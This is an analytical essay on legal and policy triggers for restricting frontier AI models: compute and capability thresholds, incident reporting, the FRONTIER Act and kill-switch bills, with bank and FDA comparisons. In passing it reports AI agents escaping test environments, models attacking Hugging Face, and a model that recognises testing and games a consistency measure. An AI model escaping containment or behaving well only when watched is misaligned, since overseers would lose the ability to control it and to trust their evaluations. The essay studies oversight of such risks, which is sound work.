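A planned trigger should pass four tests, and none of the obvious candidates passes them all. Officials must be able to observe it without taking the developer's word. It must come early enough for a review to finish before the harm begins. It must be hard for developers to hide or to stay just short of. The law must already authorise the next step, because a trigger achieves little if the agency then has to ask for new powers.

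| Possible trigger | Can officials observe it? | Is it early enough? | Is it hard to game? | What follows now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly: large runs are visible, but nobody checks the reported totals | Yes, even before training | No | Duties to test or report in Europe and California |
| Measured capability | Only with access to the developer | Usually, if developers test during training | Partly | Mostly the developer's own policy |
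| Serious incidents | Only if someone notices and reports them | Not for harm that is permanent | No, because companies can stay silent | Reporting duties, and possible recall in Europe |
| Release as open weights | Yes | Only if the developer must give notice | Yes, except for theft | No special step in the United States |
| Slow defenders | Yes, by timing their repairs | Yes | By developers, yes; by agencies, no | Nothing |

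### Training compute

Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. Belfield therefore supports using compute as a stand-in for risk.

But any fixed number of operations goes out of date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models had passed Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10²⁶, the figure California uses. They projected total computing power and assumed developers would divide it among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one, which would overwhelm a regulator that had planned for a handful of applications.

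Meanwhile, better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The threshold would then catch many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways, such as training a smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, or letting the model do more computing each time it answers. By its estimate, the last method might give a model trained with 10²⁴ operations an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶. The thresholds it reviews don't count computing done after training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the totals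 developers report. The EU can change its threshold, but its law has no formula for doing so automatically.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run, a number that stays fairly stable through 2028. This would help with the regulator's staffing more than with safety. If a rival trained a model twenty times larger, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall below this threshold but be just as dangerous as before.

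Experts also disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. These four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so two of the four would have banned the training of a model that people have used for years.

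Compute is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as an initial filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls it one of the best options available for this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead make compute the main trigger for a pause, because capability tests can miss unknown risks, and would use those tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. That arrangement is reasonable, provided someone does adjust the threshold.

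### Measured capability

The leading developers base their safety policies on what models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level is not released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

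In August 2026 OpenAI's policy worked much as a trigger should, because it took effect before release and uncertainty about the model's capabilities was enough to set it off. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

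But the Critical level may be too high a trigger. OpenAI wrote that it had rated its previous models High and that Astra had not taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If so, one of the most serious incidents of the year involved models below the Critical level. In 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high.

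Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to observe. It counts as met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the pace looks likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's prospectus for investors changed. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

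The measurements could not have settled the question. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own later estimate was also about 2, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Relying on forecasts raises the alarm earlier but makes it harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

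Not much follows automatically from meeting the threshold. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and report on its progress, but it does not promise to stop. In November it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

### What the companies have loosened

Anthropic has rewritten its triggers several times. In October 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance and began asking staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between some tests from three months to six. It turned an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. In May 2025 the company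 stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Other changes made the policy stricter, such as the first threshold for AI research, added in 2024, and the later requirement for outside review. Some of the loosening was also probably sensible. Anthropic reported that the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests, and that it had still missed the deadline once, by three days. But a company that writes its own trigger can also move it when a model gets close. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the research threshold so that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if AI was making that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason was plausible: such a trend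 might continue without accelerating. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change like this fixes a mistake in the policy or backs away from a commitment.

OpenAI loosened its release policy in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reports that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. It also moved political persuasion out of the policy and into its terms of service. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation that September, so the companies don't agree on which dangers need a trigger.

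Anthropic's promises also depend on what its rivals do. It commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures. One careless competitor close behind could release both companies from their strictest promises. A trigger set in law would remove this weakness if the competitor is American, but not if it is foreign.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Finding that a system had reached a given level would then trigger specific safeguards, but the agencies would still need tests that can distinguish one level from the next.

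### Incidents, open weights and slow defenders

An incident is the most convincing trigger because it does not depend on a forecast. The thalidomide disaster and the collapse of Mt. Gox both led to stricter laws. With hosted models, an incident often comes early enough to act on, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, as the 2025 critic of OpenAI's framework expected. But if the risk is biological weapons, waiting for an incident may leave it too late to prevent serious harm.

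Near misses can give an earlier warning. If a law counted every case in which an agent escaped its test environment, whether or not it damaged anything, regulators could tighten the rules before anyone was hurt. But the count would depend partly on how honestly companies reported. If three reported escapes triggered a licence requirement, a company with two would have a strong reason to call the next one a configuration error. Penalties for concealment would help, as would giving regulators access to test records, since Anthropic found four break-ins only by searching its own logs.

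Publishing a model's weights is much easier to observe. Once published, the weights cannot be recalled, so the duty has to begin before publication, for instance with 60 days' notice, though thieves who leaked stolen weights would not give it. Because most open models are harmless, a better trigger would combine openness with a measured skill. Developers would need approval to publish the weights of a model that reaches a set level of biological or hacking ability, but not to release it as a hosted service.

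A trigger based on defenders' readiness would depend on conditions outside the company. Suppose hospitals take 45 days on average to install an urgent software fix, and a new model can turn a published fix into an attack within a day. A regulator could require approval for models with that skill until the average fell below, say, seven days. Developers could not easily manipulate this number, but an agency that was slow to repair its own systems could keep a product off the market. For pandemics, the comparable measures would be stocks of protective equipment and the time needed to produce a vaccine, which improve over years rather than weeks.

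### What do false alarms cost?

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. A trigger catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Each year it holds on average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8 models.

Only 0.9 of the 2.8 models, or about a third, should be held. The trigger also misses one dangerous model every ten years on average.

Let *C* be the cost of holding a model, including the benefits the public loses, and *H* the harm that society avoids, on average, when the trigger catches a dangerous one. The trigger is worth having if

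0.9*H* > 2.8*C*, that is, when *H* > 3.1*C*.

This is a low bar for severe harms. If a hold costs $500 million, the averted harm must be worth about $1.6 billion. But *H* is an average over all possible outcomes, so it can be much smaller than the harm in the worst case. If a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a hold prevented half of such disasters, *H* would be $5 billion.

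Requiring approval for all 20 models would catch 0.1 more dangerous models a year than the trigger does, but it would also add 17.2 holds a year. That is worthwhile only when *H* is more than 172 times *C*, or $86 billion in this example. A fairly accurate trigger is therefore better than universal approval over a wide range of harms. Universal approval makes sense if the harm is enormous, a hold costs very little or the trigger is inaccurate.

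These results depend heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only one appears every ten years, the same trigger holds about 2.1 models a year, but fewer than one in 20 of those held are dangerous. *H* must then be more than 23 times *C*. Nobody knows which of the two rates is more realistic.

Experience would correct the estimates slowly. If one dangerous model appeared each year, a trigger that catches 90% of them would have a 59% chance of missing none in five years, and one that catches 80% would have a 33% chance. Five years without a miss would therefore not show that a trigger was good enough, and companies would spend much of that time complaining, often correctly, about false alarms.

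### How early must the alarm come?

A trigger must also leave time for the review. If a developer finishes its tests two weeks before launch and the review takes 60 days, a false alarm delays a safe model by 46 days. If the alarm comes 60 days before launch, the same review causes no delay. An early alarm therefore lowers *C* as well as the risk. This is the best argument for using compute as the first trigger, because it lets officials schedule testers months ahead.

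Capability triggers need a safety margin for the same reason. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). Suppose a developer sets its trigger at one sixth of the dangerous level and tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model is just below the trigger at one test and has grown fourfold by the next, leaving a margin of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times before the dangerous level.

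How long this lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace, at which a factor of 1.5 lasts 67 days, long enough for a 60-day review. At double that pace, which the policy defines as 81-fold growth a year, it lasts only 34 days. A margin that was adequate when lawmakers wrote it could therefore become too small if progress sped up. Anthropic dropped the sixfold rule in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say what the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the precise number, but some margin is still necessary.

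### American banks since 1991

The United States has used automatic triggers for banks for more than 30 years. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress concluded that regulators had used their discretion badly, and in 1991 it passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act to limit that discretion.

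The law sorts banks into five groups by their capital, which is roughly what would be left for the owners after the bank paid everyone else. Restrictions tighten as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth, and get permission before it opens branches or enters new lines of business. Regulators can make a bank in the next group down sell shares or replace its managers. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over, unless they document why another course would be better. A bank can therefore move from fairly free operation towards permission-first, and then towards closure, without a new law.

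Early results looked good. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital after the reform without taking more credit risk to compensate. But American banks did well in the 1990s, so the rules had not faced a severe test.

They did in 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after going through the procedure for low capital had still cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' size, as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The main problem was that capital is a late signal. A bank can make reckless loans for years while its reported capital looks healthy, and by the time it admits the losses there may be little left to save.

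The delay was even worse at Silicon Valley Bank. It still counted as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds by roughly the amount of its equity, but the official capital ratio left out most of this loss.

Unlike most AI triggers, the bank rules specify in detail what regulators must do, but they trigger action too late. AI triggers could have the same problem, because the signals are even harder to measure and there is no equivalent of a balance sheet. Bank regulators would not necessarily have done better without the triggers, since in the 1980s they had more discretion and waited longer.

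### An early-warning system for AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July, Mehta (2026) borrows from Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. His proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies. He wants to catch danger building up across several companies at once, which a review of one model at a time could miss. For example, one jailbreak might work on agents from two developers within the same few weeks.

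Under the first part of the plan, developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, break-ins and signs of deception to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to one of several standing groups of defenders, each covering one area: hacking, biology, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses such as isolating a network or revoking access. Mehta argues that researchers have become better at finding problems, but that much less exists to ensure somebody acts on them.

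The second part would scale safeguards to three measurements. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems of the day. Another measure counts hours of expert attack testing, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours with full access to a model's internals count in full, while 1,000 hours through the public interface count as 200. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A poor result would lead to more audits, tighter limits on tools or slower deployment.

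The requirements would rise gradually with recent measurements, so companies would have less reason to stop just below a threshold. A dangerous test result could still tighten the requirements at once. Officials would also watch an index of how fast the industry was advancing. If the index jumped, they would have to make a public decision and give their reasons, but they would be free to choose the outcome.

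The reporting system looks useful even if the measurements turn out badly. It would have given Australia a better chance of hearing about the Medicare breach before September. The damage formula has a more serious problem. A model with an effective training compute of 10²⁶ and an autonomy of 0.9 scores 4.5 × 10²⁵ when its reach is 0.5. In a sealed test environment, where its reach is 0.01, it scores 9 × 10²³, fifty times less. But the models that attacked Hugging Face started in a test environment. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculate the score when reach changes, but recalculating after an escape would be too late.

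A model's relative score also falls if other companies build more autonomous agents, even though the model is unchanged and no safer. And a model that can tell when it is being tested could get a good score for consistency.

Mehta acknowledges several of these weaknesses. He calls the scores estimates, proposes to calibrate them in exercises, and admits that the bank analogy could give false assurance. A failing bank can borrow from a central bank, but nobody has an equivalent rescue for a misaligned system that has spread. He also warns that officials could misuse the clearinghouse to spy on or punish developers, and proposes court review, an expiry date and limits on the data. The plan would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies he has in mind can legally demand reports.

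### Rules or judgment?

Critics of fixed triggers can cite Anthropic, which argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or stop models that are still safe. The company later decided that the skills it had chosen for its first threshold on self-copying models did not justify stronger protection, but a fixed rule would have imposed that protection anyway. An experienced official can also use evidence that nobody thought to put in a rule, such as a whistleblower's account or a strange result in an unrelated test.

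Judgment has failed in more predictable ways. Bank regulators in the 1980s kept hoping for a recovery. A developer that judges its own model loses money if it finds a danger, and an official who dislikes a company can always find some reason for doubt. In June 2026, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had judged Fable well, because the officials had not said what would count as dangerous.

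A middle course is to let the trigger impose a short hold automatically and require officials to give written reasons for ending it early. The error example shows when it is worth giving them that power. Suppose a quick expert review clears two thirds of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous models, cutting the share caught from 90% to 85%. The number of holds drops from 2.8 to about 1.5 a year. That reduction is worth the extra danger if *H* is less than about 26 times *C*, or $13 billion if a hold costs $500 million. For most hacking skills, then, letting officials end holds early may well be worth the mistakes. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the automatic hold should probably run its full length.

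## Who decides on the change, and how are the rules relaxed again?

No American statute specifies who decides whether an AI model has met a trigger or who lifts the restriction afterwards. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued after the Fable shutdown that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for using it. Members of Congress and others have since proposed several standards, which differ most on whether a model stays available while officials and its developer argue about it.

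### Who could block a model?

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, and that Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability helped persuade her. The frontier part of the draft covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

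The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without asking permission, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They would have to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, and the largest developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

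The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a plain reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster itself could be months away, as it might be with a biological attack.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Unless the danger is too urgent, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. If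 the Secretary does nothing, the restriction ends.

Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Fable's 18-day shutdown would have ended before a court could examine it, but the Secretary would at least have had to give a preliminary reason, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days.

The bill also leaves much to the discretion of one political appointee, the Secretary, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the advice. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. The bill bars the president and every agency from using any other means to block a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could perhaps still use export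 controls if they gave a different reason.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have a judge decide. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of about the same size from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency could suspend a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

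In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than he suggests, since the department has to prove a catastrophic risk to win. Hashim acknowledges that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

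The draft gives the government far less power to block models than Amodei called for in June. Hashim argues that this is because a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic, which now wants protection. Anthropic has called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, goes furthest in the other direction. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The power applies in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did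 not intend, Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Agents make unintended mistakes every day, so the scope of this power depends heavily on what counts as risky. Frazier (2026) similarly complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that, for kill switches in general, it is unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

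| Proposal | Who can block a model | What they must show | Main checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Orders lapse after 45 and then 90 days; hearing; court review of final orders; notice to Congress | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control of a system that can cause catastrophic harm | Consultation with two other senior officials | Introduced in July 2026 |
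| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Court decides without deference | Not introduced; under revision |
| Center for American Progress | Executive branch, temporarily | Left to Congress | Disclosure, court review, perhaps a congressional override | Think tank's proposal |

None of these is law. In early September the FRONTIER Act was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that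 hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Abuse or delay

The Center for American Progress gives two examples of how a president could abuse a secret power over releases. The government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner", but deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It could also demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of release. The think tank still wants the executive branch to be able to restrict a model temporarily, because Congress might not act quickly enough if a model is dangerous.

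A small calculation shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose officials want to stop a model and its developer objects. Let *g* be the chance that the officials are right, *h* the expected harm from each day a dangerous model stays available, and *c* the cost of each day without a safe one. Blocking the model during the dispute is worthwhile if

*g* × *h* > (1 − *g*) × *c*.

If a day without the model costs $10 million and officials are right one time in five, *h* must be above $40 million to justify acting first. A 1 in 25,000 chance each day of a $1 trillion disaster would reach that level. If officials also use the power against companies they dislike, and so are right only one time in 20, *h* must be above $190 million. Abuse therefore weakens the case for acting first even when the danger is real, because it makes officials' warnings less reliable.

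This counts only lost days, but a company might accept a demand about its model's political answers after a single day offline. A short time limit therefore does little to prevent intimidation. Publishing the reasons probably does more, because a false reason is easier to challenge than a secret one.

A congressional override would be weaker than it sounds. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive order of this kind only by passing a law, which the president who ordered the shutdown could veto. A stronger check would be for the order to expire after a set time unless Congress or a court extended it.

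Courts can also act quickly. In urgent cases, federal judges can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary block a model at once but requiring a judge's approval to keep the block in place after 14 days. Under that rule, officials could still have acted on the first evening of the Fable case, and a judge would have seen the case before it ended.

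### Why permission rules tend to stay

Officials who fear blame for a false approval risk even more blame by relaxing a rule. If the FDA exempts a whole type of device and one of them later kills someone, people will blame the exemption. In AI, public opinion adds to the pressure against relaxing rules. Frazier cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

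The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors a similar reason for caution. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the failure. The bill includes no matching penalty for a false alarm. But developers would choose their own auditors, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks if they need no licence, as in Anthropic's draft. Licensing should reduce that competition but not eliminate it.

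Companies that already have permission may also defend the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. A company that has spent $500 million on approval loses an advantage if the next company can skip the process, and companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby for looser rules. This incentive may be weaker for frontier AI than for taxis or professions, where people typically pay once for a licence and keep it. A frontier developer releases a new model every few months and would have to pay for approval each time.

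Governments sometimes lift permission rules. In 1978 Congress voted to end federal control over American airlines' routes and fares, although most of the large airlines opposed this. Officials cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of Ball's June 2026 prediction in Hyperdimensional that they would keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard. The wider arrangement stayed in place after both restrictions ended.

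### When American regulators relaxed the rules for medical devices

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Most devices in the top class need full approval, most in the middle class need only be shown to resemble a device already on sale, and most in the lowest class need no review. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared the types it moved with similar types it left alone.

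After a move, companies developed more and better new devices of that type, and the increase was largest among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered the market, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise, and for some types they fell.

Rogers attributes the fall to liability. Federal approval can protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that it blocks most state-law injury claims over devices that have passed the strictest review. A company that loses this protection has more to lose from a defect. This explanation fits the results, but lighter rules also make it cheaper to improve a device already on sale, which may have contributed to the fall.

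The study is good evidence that relaxing a rule need not make products more dangerous. But the FDA presumably relaxed the rules for types of device that it understood well after years of use, so we can't infer what would happen with a product whose risks are unknown. Lawsuits also work better for a faulty device than for an epidemic that nobody can trace to a model, so lawmakers can relax the rules most safely for harms that courts can handle instead. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state law in force, so people should still be able to bring ordinary injury suits against developers, but it would protect licensed auditors from nearly all claims over a catastrophe.

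### Ways to loosen a rule

Lawmakers can give the whole rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to argue for it again. This works only if officials cannot get the same power from another source. The main law behind American export controls lapsed in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The FRONTIER Act's ban on using other powers therefore matters, although officials might find a way around it.

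A restriction on a single model can lapse unless officials renew it with reasons. But renewal can become a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order, a final order and one renewal could block a model for 45 + 90 + 90 = 225 days. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, as AISI estimated, one would probably have caught up with the blocked model by then. A second renewal should require much better reasons than the first, or a different person to approve it.

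Officials can also reduce supervision as evidence builds up, as in Utah's prescription pilots. This is harder for a product that keeps changing, because a year of safe use is weaker evidence about a version with new tools. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary define which changes to a model are substantial enough to need a new risk assessment. The Act gives publishing the weights as one example. A rule on supervision could use the same definition to decide when a developer returns to an earlier stage.

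Finally, regulators can exempt a capability once it is common. American law once treated encryption software as a munition, and Mark and Scher describe how Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed a licence to publish his encryption program abroad. By January 2000, the government had dropped most of these restrictions. Similar software was by then widely available outside the United States, so the restrictions burdened American companies without keeping encryption from anyone else.

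The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a skill still counts towards catastrophic risk once rival models offer it. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that "is not publicly available", which suggests that the skill would stop counting. But its exemption for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Anthropic's defence of Fable, that other models could do the same, might therefore succeed under the definition but fail under the exemption.

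Officials may raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even though they must consider improvements in training methods when they review it, and those improvements would often justify a lower threshold. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication, and by then an open model might already match the models the increase exempts.

### One model through the full cycle

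Suppose a developer plans to launch a hosted model called Heron on June 1. The law in this example requires a hold on any model that can turn more than five of 20 newly published software fixes into working attacks. On April 2, Heron manages 12. The numbers are invented to illustrate what a regulator would have to specify.

The hold starts on April 2 and keeps Heron in a sealed test environment for up to 45 days. Before Heron can leave, the developer must show that the model's weights are secure and that the developer can switch it off within an hour. Outside testers with full access must also find that its filters stop attack requests. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would succeed, provided real attackers behave like the testers. The filters fail the test if any single trick gets past them every time, however low the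 average success rate. The testers also check that Heron gives no real help with biological weapons.

If officials miss the deadline, Heron moves to a limited release, so they can't block the model or release it to everyone simply by failing to decide. If a model fails the biology test, however, it should stay on hold until the developer fixes the problem, with a judge reviewing the reasons for the hold every few months.

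In the limited release, which starts on May 17, 300 organisations that maintain browsers, operating systems and hospital software may use Heron for 60 days. They must report the serious flaws they find, and Heron can move to the next stage only once they have fixed 90% of them. Because trusted partners don't try to misuse Heron as criminals would, the developer also pays outsiders to attack its filters during this period. Officials can extend the stage once, by 30 days, if they publish their reasons. Without that cap, one slow software company could keep Heron off the market indefinitely.

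Heron goes on general release on July 16, 45 days later than planned. At $10 million a day, the delay has cost $450 million, less whatever the limited release earned. For 90 days the developer reviews every suspicious session within a day and reports to the regulator weekly. It may switch to monthly reports if confirmed serious misuse stays below a rate fixed in advance and its own staff, rather than victims, find most of the cases. Weekly reports resume automatically if misuse rises above that rate.

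**The exemption takes effect on March 1 of the next year.** By December 1, two open-weight models have matched Heron's score. Both must stay available for 90 days, and neither may have been trained mainly on Heron's outputs, because otherwise a developer could win an exemption by helping someone copy its model. The regulator then raises the trigger from five attacks to 12, because holding back another model with Heron's skill would no longer protect anyone. The skill is still as dangerous as before, so the developer still has to report incidents and can still face lawsuits, and hospitals still have to install fixes quickly.

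The exemption applies to a level of skill, not to a product name, so Heron 2 goes on hold that April when it turns 19 of the 20 fixes into attacks.
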